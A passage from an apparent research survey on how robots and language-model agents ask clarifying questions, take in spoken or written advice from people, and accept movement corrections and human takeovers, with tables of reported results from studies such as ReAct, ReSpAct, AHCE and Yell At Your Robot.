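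The equation has no term for the length of the route, so the drone would interrupt the operator to choose between two routes that differ in length by a metre. If it were programmed to weigh the benefit of a question against the burden on the operator, it would take the longer route without asking.

In 25 simulated scenarios, the selective system and a version that asked about every uncertainty both always succeeded, but the selective system asked 57% fewer questions. A version that never asked succeeded in 71% of the simple scenarios and 40% of the complex ones. With a real drone and spoken dialogue, the selective system averaged 1.3 questions per command, compared with 2.7 for the version that asked about everything. Both had a 100% success rate, but this is based on one flight for each of three commands.

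#### Reading movement instead of asking

A separate mode of the same system infers what a person is doing from their movements. It applies when a person and a robot share a list of tasks, some of which either can do alone and some of which need both. For each remaining task i, the robot scores the evidence that the person is heading there:

evidence = e^(−0.3 × distance + heading)

The heading term is the cosine of the angle between the person's movement and the direction of the task. It is 1 when the person is moving straight towards the task and 0 when moving at right angles to it. If two tasks are equally far away and the person moves straight towards one and at right angles to the other, the evidence favours the first by odds of e to 1, a probability of about 73%. The robot blends each new reading with its earlier estimate, so one stray step doesn't overturn the estimate.

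When the leading task reaches a probability of at least 50%, the robot can change its own target. If the task needs both the person and the robot, the robot goes there too. If the person can do it alone, the robot picks a different task to avoid duplicating their work.

Fang and colleagues compared this mode with a robot that always went to the nearest unfinished task. In physical tests where a person steered a ground vehicle and the drone flew itself, the average time fell from 27.6 to 20.6 seconds. In 95% of cases, the person next finished the task the robot had rated most likely. In simulation, its predictions were 91% accurate when people moved purposefully and 71% accurate when their movements were ambiguous.

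The system chooses between observation and questions according to the type of task. It can't yet switch from observing to asking when movement is ambiguous, which is when a question would help most. Fang and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Open questions about buildings and untidy desks

Yes-or-no questions work well when the robot can list the things a person might want. But a person who asks for a structure in Minecraft or a tidy desk may have any of a huge number of arrangements in mind.

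Madge and Poesio (2024), in *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents*, studied a two-player building game. The architect sees the target structure and gives instructions, and the builder places the blocks without seeing the target. A language model playing the builder returns a list of blocks with their coordinates and colours, and it can add a question.

In one example, a person told GPT-4 to "place a block on the ground", and it asked what colour the block should be and where to put it. The person answered only "red", which Madge and Poesio treat as a sufficient answer even though it didn't specify a location. An agent can use an open question to ask for several missing details in one interruption, but it then has to check which ones the reply provided.

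On a standard test of how well the builder follows instructions, GPT-4 interpreted 37.6% correctly, compared with 27.1% for an earlier purpose-built system. Madge and Poesio showed that a general model can ask a sensible question without special training, but they didn't measure whether asking questions improved the finished structures.

*CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) uses open questions to clarify commands such as "tidy the desk up". A chatbot based on Llama 3.2 is given a photograph and asks what the person wants to move, store or throw away. When it judges that it has enough information, it writes a description of the desired result. Image-editing software then moves or removes the objects in the photograph and fills in the gaps. The person sees the edited picture and can ask for changes.

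The picture works as a yes-or-no question about the entire arrangement. A person can see at a glance that the books are on the wrong shelf, which might otherwise take many separate questions to find out. Checking before a robot starts work would also avoid having to undo the result.

Six people used three versions of the system on three scenes and rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. In one version, Google's Gemini 2.0 created a picture directly from the vague command. In the mixed version, CLARA asked the questions and Gemini created the picture from the clarified description.

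| Statement | Gemini alone | CLARA's questions, Gemini's picture | CLARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture reflects my intention | 1.40 | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| The fixed parts of the scene stayed the same | 3.00 | 3.60 | 3.89 |
| I am satisfied with the interaction | 1.30 | 3.17 | 3.37 |

Since both versions with questions scored about the same on intention, most of that gain probably came from the dialogue rather than the choice of image software. Both still scored just below the middle of the scale. The study measured opinions of pictures from early 2025 software and did not have a robot move anything. Bekris and colleagues also don't report how long the dialogues took or how tiring people found them, so it is unclear whether the better pictures were worth the extra effort.

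### From templates to conversation

Agents that learn what to ask have had their strongest results in the most restricted setting. Ramrakhya and colleagues expect the rewards a language model assigns to be less accurate when an agent can ask anything, because judging an open question is harder than checking it against a list. A model would also have to produce answers and rewards throughout training, which takes tens of millions of steps.

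Their simulated user has the complete layout of the apartment and the exact location of the cup, but a person may want the robot to search because they don't know where the cup is. They also may not know which cup the robot would call "large". A person might also answer "either of the red ones", which should end the questioning but can't be expressed as "yes" or "no".

Looser replies can be hard for models to use, as Pathak and Krishna found when their simulated user only hinted at the cause of a failure. A language model is also not always a good stand-in for the person. When Madge and Poesio had GPT-4 play the architect, it described simple structures accurately but needed repeated exchanges to reach the right instructions for a complex one.

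Some researchers have begun to use less rigid formats. *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, 2025) lets a person and an agent talk in natural language while the agent looks for one object among several similar ones, and aims to keep the dialogue short. Fang and colleagues' drone system is less open-ended. A program decides which facts are worth asking about, and a language model words the question and interprets the spoken reply. The operator can speak freely, but the program needs only a definite answer about each obstacle, such as whether the drone can fly through the smoke.

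## Turning a person's words into a revised plan

Advice in a person's own words is harder for an agent to use than a yes-or-no answer. If someone tells a Minecraft agent to dig down for stone, the planner has to work out which steps of the plan to change and how long the advice applies.

### Early methods

*Inner Monologue* adds a person's remark to the planner's prompt. Huang and colleagues found that this could be enough to redirect a robot mid-task. In one case, a person changed the goal partway through and later said "finish the previous task", and the planner switched correctly both times. After "please stop", it chose "done". When a robot couldn't lift a purple block, a person mentioned that the block was too heavy, and the planner proposed finding a lighter one.

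The prompt contained no worked examples of such exchanges. Huang and colleagues present the exchanges as individual cases and note that the planner handled some more consistently than others.

In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the planner writes short "thoughts" between its actions, for instance to split a goal into parts or list places where a lamp might be. These thoughts stay in the prompt and influence later actions, so a person can correct the agent by editing them. In one failed ALFWorld game, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. Otherwise, the person would have had to type dozens of actions. Editing a thought can also correct a belief that affects many later steps, which overriding a single action may not do. This was a single example, and the paper leaves a systematic study to future work.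 The person also has to read the agent's reasoning closely enough to find the sentence that caused the failure.

ReAct's thoughts helped even when nobody edited them. With its best prompt, ReAct succeeded in 71% of 134 ALFWorld games. A version in the style of *Inner Monologue*, with thoughts limited to the goal and the current sub-goal, reached 53%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's benefits depend on examples written for the particular kind of task, so some of the benefit is due to the person who writes the prompt.

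In *VOYAGER*, GPT-4 normally sets the Minecraft agent's tasks and checks the results. Wang and colleagues also let a person take either role while the agent built a house and a portal to the Nether, another part of the game world. GPT-4 received only text in these experiments and couldn't see a misplaced wall, so the person acting as critic looked at the structure and described what was wrong. The planner then rewrote its program. When setting tasks, the person divided the building work into smaller goals and gave them to the agent one at a time.

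The agent built both structures in a demonstration, but Wang and colleagues measured only the automated versions of the two roles. Removing the automatic check reduced the number of different items the agent discovered by 73%, and choosing tasks at random instead of with GPT-4 reduced it by 93%. A list of tasks people had written in advance also did worse than GPT-4's choices, partly because it couldn't adapt to the agent's situation. A person watching the game can adapt, but the experiments don't show how much that helps.

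### Speaking as one of the agent's actions

*ReSpAct* (Dongre, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended ReAct so that the planner can choose at each step to think, act in the game or speak to the user. The agent adds the user's reply to its record of observations, which the planner reads before every later step. The planner decides when to ask by following worked examples in the prompt, which include speech at useful moments, rather than a separate rule.

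In one ALFWorld game, the agent needed a tomato. It listed 20 likely places (a fridge, four countertops and fifteen cabinets) and asked where to start. The user replied that there was one in the garbage can, which wasn't on the list, so the answer replaced the agent's whole search plan. In another game, the agent found four tissue boxes when it needed two and asked which ones to take. The answer to that question only filled in a detail of the plan.

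The next table shows success rates on the same 134 games. A simulated user, which knew where everything was, answered the questions. To check whether this knowledge explained the gains, Dongre and colleagues also ran ReAct with hints about where to find the objects.

| Planner | ReAct | ReAct with location hints | ReSpAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, average over six prompts | 79.4% | 83.6% | 85.3% |
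| GPT-4o, best of six prompts | 80.6% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, average | 50.0% | – | 67.2% |

With GPT-4o, ReSpAct beat ReAct by an average of 5.9 percentage points, and the hints alone closed 4.2 points of that gap. The remaining 1.7 points are about two games out of 134. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning where things were, rather than from conversation. Llama gained much more from speaking, but it is unclear why, because the hints were not tested with it.

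Tests with simulated users may also underestimate how much a person can contribute. On WebShop, a non-embodied online shopping task, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 12% of tasks with a simulated user and 50% with a human. Dongre and colleagues caution that relying too heavily on the user makes an agent inefficient and frustrating.

### AHCE: questioning an expert

When giving advice, an expert may leave out something the agent needs because it seems obvious to them. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) address this with AHCE, a Minecraft system that puts a second language model between the expert and the planner.

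1. The planner splits a task, such as crafting a stone pickaxe, into sub-tasks. A controller that sees only the game's images attempts each one. A sub-task fails if it takes too many steps.
2. A counter tracks consecutive failures. After each of the first three, the agent tries to correct itself. After the fourth, the program requests help.
3. The second model, here called the questioner, reasons about the problem and writes a question for the expert. It continues reasoning with the expert's reply and can ask further questions. When it has enough information, it writes a corrective plan.
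4. The program adds this plan to the planner's instructions, and the planner produces new sub-tasks. Certain phrases also trigger prepared movements. For example, "get out of the desert" can make the agent walk forward for ten seconds.

Wang, He and Lu distinguish between missing rules and missing strategies. If the plan has the agent mine stone with its bare hands, the planner is missing a rule, which a game manual could supply. If the agent has a pickaxe but wanders the surface looking for stone, the planner is missing a strategy, and a person who hears what the agent has been doing can suggest that it dig.

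#### Training the questioner

The questioner is a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Wang, He and Lu trained it by reinforcement learning on MuSiQue, a collection of text questions that each require several facts to answer. They wanted to teach the model to consult an outside source without teaching it anything about Minecraft. In the game, the expert replaces that source.

As with *ESearch-R1*, training compares a group of attempts at the same question and favours those with above-average rewards. Attempt i, with reward r_i, receives the score

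A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two attempts earn 1 and two earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the attempts that earned 1 score +1 and those that earned 0 score −1. This training gave the questioner no practice with people, whose replies may be vaguer than a passage of reference text.

#### Results on 15 tasks

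Ten people with Minecraft experience served as experts, and each went through all 15 tasks. Easy tasks took one to three reasoning steps, medium tasks four or five, and hard tasks six to nine. The agent completed every easy task without help. In the "raw advice" version, the expert read the agent's action log and gave advice without the questioner's involvement.

| Version | Success, medium | Success, hard | Expert's time, medium | Expert's time, hard |
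|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64% | 10% | – | – |
| Raw advice | 86% | 68% | 81 s | 310 s |
| AHCE, 7B questioner | 94% | 78% | 57 s | 122 s |
| AHCE, 32B questioner | 96% | 82% | 33 s | 79 s |

The paper's abstract gives the improvements as 32% on normal tasks and nearly 70% on highly difficult ones. Both figures are percentage points. The larger questioner raised success on medium tasks from 64% to 96%, a relative increase of 50%. On hard tasks, it raised success by 72 points, and the smaller questioner raised it by 68, which matches "nearly 70%". The agent succeeded about eight times as often on hard tasks.

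Wang, He and Lu describe the human intervention as minimal, but they measured the expert's time and not the number of interventions, so their results don't give a help rate by steps or by tasks. With the larger questioner, the expert spent an average of 79 seconds on a hard task that took 21 minutes, or 6% of the time. The clock started when the expert began to read the question, so the 79 seconds exclude any time spent waiting for a question.

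Most of the gain in success came from the expert's raw advice, which raised success on hard tasks by 58 points. The larger questioner added another 14. It had a greater effect on the expert's time, which fell by about three quarters, though part of that reduction may be because a question is quicker to read than a log. The experiment didn't test an untrained model as the questioner, so it didn't isolate the effect of the reinforcement learning.

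#### Why the agent waits for a fourth failure

To choose the limit of three failures, Wang, He and Lu varied it on two tasks. The agent succeeded every time at crafting a wooden sword until the limit rose above five, but its success rate at crafting a stone pickaxe fell sharply once the limit exceeded three. They attribute this to the agent getting into situations it can't recover from by itself.

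Asking sooner takes more of the expert's time. On the pickaxe task, raising the limit from one to three cut the expert's share of total time from nearly 30% to about 10%. Beyond that, the expert's time levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds, which Wang, He and Lu see as the minimum a person needs to diagnose the problem and explain what the agent is missing.

The limit of three was therefore a compromise based on two crafting tasks, which also serve as examples of the benchmark's difficulty levels. It may suit other tasks less well.

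### Training the planner to use the answer

In *InteLiPlan*, Ly, Lu and Havoutis (2024) trained a household robot's planner itself to report a failure and act on the person's reply. Before the robot moves, the system checks whether the camera can see the requested object and whether the robot can reach it. The planner receives both results as text. If a check fails, or if several objects match the request, the planner explains the problem and asks for guidance. If the person says the object is in the cupboard, for example, the planner should add a step to open the cupboard.

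The training data was 300 text examples covering these kinds of failure. Ly and colleagues compared the trained planners with the same models given only a prompt and worked examples. The table shows planning success for requests and objects that were not in the training data. In the tests with a failure, the planner had to explain the problem correctly and then revise its plan to follow the person's guidance.

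| Planner | No failure | With a failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B, prompt only | 96% | 39% |
| DeepSeek 8B, trained | 98% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B, prompt only | 79% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 100% | 95% |

DeepSeek could write good plans from a prompt alone, but it usually failed when it had to diagnose a problem and use advice. Training it on a few hundred examples closed most of that gap. The tests covered only a limited set of fetching tasks, so advice about cooking or cleaning may need more training.

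Ly and colleagues also used the trained planner on a Toyota service robot and on a four-legged robot with an arm. Each robot planned correctly in all ten trials that involved one failure. In trials with two failures in a row, with the object first out of sight and then out of reach, each planned correctly nine times out of ten. Planning took less than seven seconds on the robot's own computer, most of it spent checking whether the object was within reach. *InteLiPlan* revises only the sequence of actions, so correcting a movement in progress requires other methods.

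### Receiving a message in mid-action

A planner that reads new messages only between actions can react slowly. Suppose an action takes 20 seconds and planning takes 4. If a person speaks 2 seconds into the action, the robot finishes the action 18 seconds later, plans for 4 seconds, and starts the new action 22 seconds after the person spoke. VOYAGER avoids this problem by pausing the game while the planner works, but a physical environment such as a kitchen can't be paused.

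In *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) run planning and acting as parallel processes. The planning process repeatedly reads the agent's observations, recent chat messages and the current action. Each time, the language model proposes a new action and decides whether it should interrupt the current one. The proposal goes into a buffer that holds one action, so each new proposal overwrites the last.

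The acting process carries out a skill. If the planner signals an interruption, the agent abandons the skill and starts the action in the buffer. Otherwise, it finishes the skill and then takes whatever action is in the buffer. In the example above, the planner would finish its current call and read the message in the next one, so the agent could change course within 8 seconds instead of 22.

Parallel planning also saves time when nothing interrupts the agent. For n actions, Li and colleagues give the total times as

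one after the other = sum over all k of (plan_k + act_k)

in parallel = plan_1 + sum from k = 2 to n of max(plan_k, act_(k−1)) + act_n

Here plan_k is the time needed to plan action k, and act_k the time needed to carry it out. Three actions with the times above take 72 seconds one after the other and 64 seconds in parallel. Li and colleagues consider this modest saving secondary to the faster reactions. In fights between teams of agents, the parallel version had a clear advantage, which the researchers attribute mainly to interruptions.

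The messages in these experiments came from other agents. A person's correction could enter through the same chat, but the language model would still classify it as urgent or not. If the model classified "stop" as not urgent, the robot would carry on, so a physical robot also needs a stop command that bypasses the planner.

### Changing a task that is already running

After receiving the correction "use another cup", a planner has to work out which completed steps still count. If the robot is holding the first cup, it has to put that cup down. If it has already filled the coffee machine, it shouldn't do so again.

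*Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models handle such changes. Four of the researchers directed a virtual household robot and collected 484 remarks, including some that deliberately interrupted a task. For each remark, the model received a list of the objects under discussion, the object in the robot's hand and the old plan, with every step marked as successful, failed or not attempted. The model wrote a new plan, which counted as correct only if every action and object matched a reference plan.

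In one example, the robot had picked up an egg and carried it to the counter when the user told it to take the egg to the pot instead. GPT-4.1, which interpreted the remarks during data collection, planned to pick up the egg and then place it in the pot. The first step was wrong because the robot was already holding the egg.

The table shows the accuracy of two smaller models that the researchers chose for frequent use in conversation. Each prompt included ten similar examples.

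| When the person spoke | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| While the robot was idle after a success | 74% | 71% |
| During a task, after a successful step | 50% | 50% |
| During a task, after a failed step | 42% | 30% |

The last two rows are each based on fewer than 40 remarks, but the drop is large for both models. Larger models may do better. People without the researchers' training may give less precise instructions, which would make the task harder.

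Revising a plan is difficult partly because the model must also write out again the steps that should stay the same. Suppose the robot is making coffee and the user notices that the cup is dirty. In the new plan, the robot should wash the cup and then resume the old task. Stoyanchev and colleagues let the model write "continue" after the new steps, and an ordinary program filled in the rest of the old plan. With this shortcut, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 24% to 50% after a successful step and from 33% to 42% after a failed step.

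Relevant examples helped too. The researchers selected past remarks that came from the same kind of situation and involved similar objects, plans and wording. With five of these examples, GPT-5-mini interpreted 67% of all remarks correctly, compared with 66% for 40 chosen at random from the same kind of situation.

### Advice that is ignored, over-applied or lost

Feedback in the prompt doesn't always change the plan. Huang and colleagues found that planners could fail to use the feedback they received and propose skills for objects that weren't in the scene. In an extreme test, Stoyanchev and colleagues included the correct answer to each remark among the ten examples in the prompt, but GPT-5-mini still got 12% of the plans wrong and Qwen3-4B got 6% wrong. A program can catch some of these errors by checking whether the objects in a plan exist and whether the plan has changed since the person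 spoke.

Advice can also affect steps it wasn't meant for. A planner that treats "wash the cup" as a new goal may wash the cup and not return to the coffee task. The "continue" shortcut reduces this risk because the program restores the unfinished steps. AHCE adds advice to the planner's general instructions, so "dig down" could still influence the planner when the agent later needs wood. AHCE's prepared movements are even less tailored to the situation, since walking forward for ten seconds helps only if the agent is near the edge of the desert and facing the right way. Wang, He and Lu didn't measure how often their agent applied advice too broadly.

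Other advice is lost before the agent has finished using it. To save memory and time, *InteLiPlan* keeps a record of only the original request and the latest failure. If a person says the cup is in the cupboard and the robot then reports that the cup is out of reach, the next prompt may no longer include the cup's location. The planner did well in trials with two failures, but its training examples had at most two rounds of conversation. In Li and colleagues' system, the planner sees only recent chat messages, and a new proposal can overwrite an action based on someone's advice before the agent carries it out.

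Repeating advice in every prompt keeps it from getting lost, but it can also influence steps it wasn't meant for. A designer could store each piece of advice with a condition for when it ends, such as "dig down until you have three blocks of stone". The program could then remove the advice from the prompt once the agent's inventory showed three blocks, before the planner started the next sub-task.

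## Correcting movements and taking over control

A robot can have the right plan and still fail to carry it out. If the step is "put the tape holder into the bag" and the holder fits with 2 millimetres to spare, a one-centimetre error is enough to miss. A planner that chooses from a list of skills can repeat the skill, but it can't shift the movement a centimetre to the left because the list has no skill for that.

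Replanning is also slow compared with the arm's movements. Most of the robots in *π0.7* (2026), which presents a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, carry out 50 commands a second. If a new plan takes four seconds, the arm makes 200 movements in the meantime and may knock the cup over. A correction to a movement therefore needs a finer vocabulary than a skill list and must take effect while the arm is still moving.

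### Overriding an instruction by voice

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu et al., 2024) splits control of a two-armed robot between two networks. Every four seconds, a high-level policy generates a short instruction from recent camera images, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns the instruction and the images into arm movements. A person who sees a problem says "stop" and then gives a correction, such as "move a bit to the left".

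If the person has intervened, the low-level policy follows the person's command. Otherwise, it follows the instruction that the high-level policy scores highest.

The system saves each correction with the camera images, starting two seconds before the person spoke to allow for reaction time. The researchers then fine-tune the high-level policy on these recordings and the original training data, so that it learns to issue such corrections itself. The low-level policy stays the same, so nobody has to demonstrate the movement again.

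They tested the robot on three long tasks, with 20 trials per setting. The table shows the gain in success rate over the original robot, in percentage points. Each range covers the stages of a task, such as packing one, two or three items.

| Task | Gain with live corrections | Gain after fine-tuning, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
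| Scooping three ingredients into a bag of trail mix | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Wiping sticky sweets off a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

The paper's introduction describes the live improvement as "from 15% to 50%", which matches the range of gains in the table, although it reads like a before-and-after comparison. The original robot packed one item in 65% of trials, two in 20% and all three in none.

Fine-tuning needed few spoken corrections, which added only 4–11% to the number of segments in the original dataset. The original data also included corrections, but the high-level policy rarely issued any before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it began, for example, to instruct the robot to open its gripper wider before trying a grasp again.

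Even with a person choosing the instructions, the robot was far from perfect. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from the low-level policy. That policy could follow "move a bit to the left" only because its training data included such phrases. For bag packing alone, operators recorded 1,170 demonstrations and described their movements aloud, using about 1,000 different commands. The people who corrected the robot had no background in robotics research, but operators like them had recorded the demonstrations. They therefore probably knew which phrases would work, and a newcomer might do less well.

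### Corrections at a lower and a higher level

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies corrections at a level closer to motor control. The model first predicts a "language motion", such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right", and then predicts the exact action from that phrase, the task and the camera image. A program labelled the training data from the direction of each recorded movement, producing more than 2,500 phrases.

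To correct the robot, a person presses a key and types a different phrase or uses a shortcut. At regular intervals, the system prompts the person to keep the phrase, change it or return control to the model. The person doesn't have to specify the exact path, because the same phrase can produce different movements in different tasks. "Move arm left" brings a packet of oatmeal over a bowl in one task and fits a lid onto a jar in another.

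On eight kitchen tasks, RT-H succeeded in 40% of trials on its own and in nearly all of them with live corrections. After training on 30 corrected episodes per task, it succeeded in 63% without help. Belkhale and colleagues also trained RT-2, an earlier model that predicts actions directly, on the same number of episodes in which a person had taken over using virtual-reality controls, and its success rate fell from 25% to 13%. They suspect that the person's movements differed too much from those in the original training data, whereas RT-H's own action model had produced the movements in its corrected episodes. The comparison covers one round of training with little data, so it doesn't show that takeovers are generally poor training material.

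In *Yell At Your Robot* and RT-H, the person's words have to work as a command to the arm. A remark like "That's not trash" doesn't, because it leaves out what the robot should do instead. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to turn such remarks, together with the current camera images, into commands for a VLA. If the gripper is holding a bowl, the command might be to put it back down. The vision-language model runs once a second, and also as soon as the person speaks.

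Because collecting enough real remarks to train this model would have taken a long time, the researchers cut recorded demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds and had another model generate remarks that could have led to each one. Without the generated remarks in its training data, the robot ignored clarifications such as "this is not trash".

In tests of clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, Hi Robot's commands matched the request and the scene more than 40% more often than GPT-4o's. A VLA that received people's remarks directly didn't react to feedback during the task. When an expert chose the commands, the VLA carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of Hi Robot's failures came from misinterpreting the person. In *Yell At Your Robot*, by contrast, the arms often failed to carry out instructions even when a person chose them.

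### Whether the words change the movement

Later work widened the range of commands a VLA accepts. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used other models to generate nearly two million commands from 38,000 ordinary task labels. These include sub-tasks, single motions, paths for the gripper and points in the camera image. If a VLA doesn't recognize an object's name, a person or planner can tell it to pick up the object at a particular point.

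With π0.7, a person can coach a robot through an unfamiliar task. Physical Intelligence tried this on kitchen-appliance tasks for which it had collected no demonstrations. The Decoder reports in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* that the robot failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer unaided but managed it with step-by-step instructions. As in *Yell At Your Robot*, a high-level policy can learn from the recorded coaching to give the instructions itself.

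A VLA without such training may not use a correction at all. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, collected failed runs by five VLAs on a simulated arm and repeated each run in three ways. A plain retry changed only the random seed, which sets the chance variation in the VLA's movements. A second run added to the instruction a correction written by a vision-language model that had seen the failure. A third added the same correction with its content reversed, such as "right" in place of "left".

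Three general-purpose VLAs succeeded in 28.2% of cases when they simply retried, 12.8% when given correct advice and 11.8% when given reversed advice. The runs with advice, whether correct or reversed, kept the original random seed, which may have favoured the plain retries. But reversed advice worked almost as well as correct advice under the same conditions, so the VLAs gained little or nothing from the content of the advice.

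Park and colleagues suspected the training data, which usually pairs a whole demonstration with one instruction. They retrained the VLAs with a sentence describing each segment of a demonstration, such as one saying that the arm moves left. The arm then moved in the direction given in the correction in about 84% of episodes, compared with 53% for VLAs retrained without these sentences and 50% by chance, but success rates didn't consistently rise.

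The improvement also didn't extend to other kinds of advice. In one test, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction named the open side. In every successful run, the robot passed over the barrier, which counted as ignoring the instruction. When the instruction named the end of the carrot to grasp, the retrained VLAs did no better than chance. Their new training sentences were mostly about directions and rarely mentioned parts of objects.

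RT-H and *Yell At Your Robot* avoided much of this problem by training on the kinds of phrases people would later use. But better wording can't always make up for missing training, because a VLA may ignore language or lack the necessary skill (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026, *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*). For example, a robot that has only learned to pick things up and put them down won't pour from a cup, however the request is worded.

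### What one sentence can fix

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turn a person's sentence into a small addition to the VLA's movements. They leave the network unchanged ("frozen") and avoid relying on its grasp of language. To find out where this method could help, one of them labelled the failures of two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on tasks with unfamiliar instructions. The table shows the share of failing instructions in each class.

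| Failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | 47% | 50% | Asked for the middle bowl in a row, the robot takes the one in the middle of the camera image |
| Wrong object | 25% | 22% | Asked for the milk, it takes a can |
| Misjudged movement | 23% | 22% | It reaches the right object, but the grasp is too shallow |
| Abandoned plan | 5% | 7% | It completes the first part of the task and not the second |

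The method targets only misjudged movements, where the robot has the right object and plan but moves too far, too little or too weakly. A person watches one failed run and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini converts each clause into four items: the axis (vertical), the direction (down), the size ("more") and the time window (from 1 to 2 seconds). The program then calculates

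corrected action = VLA's action + bias

bias on an axis at time t = sum over clauses of w × φ(t)

The weight w sets the size and direction of the push. "Slightly" means 0.3–0.5 of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 0.5–0.8 and "much" means 0.8–1.0. The function φ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the time window, so the push fades in and out. If the model picks 0.6 for "more", the arm receives an extra downward push that peaks at 60% of the largest step. When the window ends, the VLA finishes the task alone.

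In simulation, the researchers replayed these corrections on failed runs. On familiar tasks, this turned 65 of 139 failures into successes and raised the overall success rate from 93.1% to 96.3%. With unfamiliar instructions, it turned 33 of 328 failures into successes and raised the rate from 27.1% to 34.4%.

These figures don't account for any harm the same correction would do to runs that would have succeeded without it. When the researchers applied one correction to all 50 runs of a microwave task, it rescued five of the nine failed runs but made eight of the 41 successful runs fail, which would have lowered the success rate from 82% to 76%. They also didn't test plain retries, which rescued many failed runs in Park and colleagues' experiment.

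The test with a real arm is more convincing because the correction applied to every trial. After the researchers moved the robot's base, the robot often missed its grasps. They wrote one sentence for each failing set of ten trials, which took 40 to 80 seconds.

| Task after the base moved | Successes without correction | Successes with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object (each of two set-ups) | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
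| Pick and place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Folding a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Folding and stacking failed because the robot completed at most one step, and a push in some direction can't supply the missing steps. A push also can't specify "the other bowl". More than 70% of the failing instructions in simulation were of these kinds, though a sentence that changes the target or plan, as in Hi Robot, might help with some of them.

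The correction works best when the robot makes the same mistake each time. It fixed nine of ten failures at putting a bowl in a drawer, but did worst at closing a drawer, where the failures varied. The VLA doesn't learn from the sentence, so a new table height may require a new sentence.

Kwon and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini write corrections from the failure videos, but it rescued no runs in up to ten attempts at each. They conclude that people contribute a sense of how large the error was and when it happened. However, they tested only one small model with a simple prompt. They also wrote the human corrections themselves, so the test doesn't show how well an ordinary user would do.

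### Taking over and reporting back

When an object has rolled off the table and the robot can't pick it up, advice may be useless. A person can take over, but the planner's information about the world is then out of date. If an operator puts a dropped towel in the collection box and returns control, the planner may send the robot to look for the towel on the floor.

In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues add a report to the takeover. Their planner, OpenAI's o3, has five skills: navigate, detect an object, pick, place and ask for help.

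1. When an action fails, the planner chooses between another attempt and a request for help.
2. The request describes the problem, for example that the robot can't find the object. Planning pauses.
3. The operator steers the robot remotely and completes the action.
4. The operator reports the result in words, for instance that the towel is now on top of the second robot.
5. The planner adds the report to its record and chooses the next action from there.

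Twelve people tested the system with two robots, one with an arm and one that carried a box. The robots had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of rubbish. In the full-control condition, participants steered both robots throughout, using a headset for the arm and a phone for the carrier.

| Condition | Pieces collected, average | Easy objects | Difficult objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human control | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
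| Help on request | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| No help | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without help, the robot got stuck in loops. In some runs it dropped an object without noticing and then kept searching for it. Help on request worked nearly as well as full control with easy objects, but less well with crumpled paper and empty bottles. Some participants typed advice when they should have taken over, and others crashed one robot into the other while placing an object.

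Overall workload scores didn't differ significantly between the conditions, although some participants said that help on request was less tiring. Everyone used full control first, so practice may have improved the later results. The experiment shows that a takeover can get a stuck robot moving again, but it had no condition in which the operator took over without reporting back, so it doesn't show how much the report contributed.

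### Speech, physical guidance or takeover

A person standing next to a robot can also push its arm. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), the arm gives way while the person pushes. When the person lets go, the robot plans a new path from the arm's new position to the nearest suitable goal. The researchers used 3,585 such corrections from 120 participants. Pushing the arm is quick and needs no special vocabulary, but the robot has to infer what the person wanted.

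| Way of correcting | Speed | Precision | Skill required | Information left for the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Takes a second or two to say | Direction and rough size, if the robot has learned the phrase | Little, apart from knowing which phrases work | The words, which can include a reason |
| Physical guidance | Immediate | Fine, within the person's reach | Little | A new arm position, without a reason |
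| Remote takeover | Slow to start, then continuous | Depends on the operator and the controls | Practice with the controls | A changed scene, which the operator has to describe |

How much skill a person needs also depends on the task. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot arm three tasks. Guiding the arm by hand produced the shortest demonstrations and the lowest workload. It also worked best for tasks requiring sustained contact or a particular orientation, while a joystick worked best for picking up a simple peg. The participants gave complete demonstrations, so the results may not apply to brief corrections.

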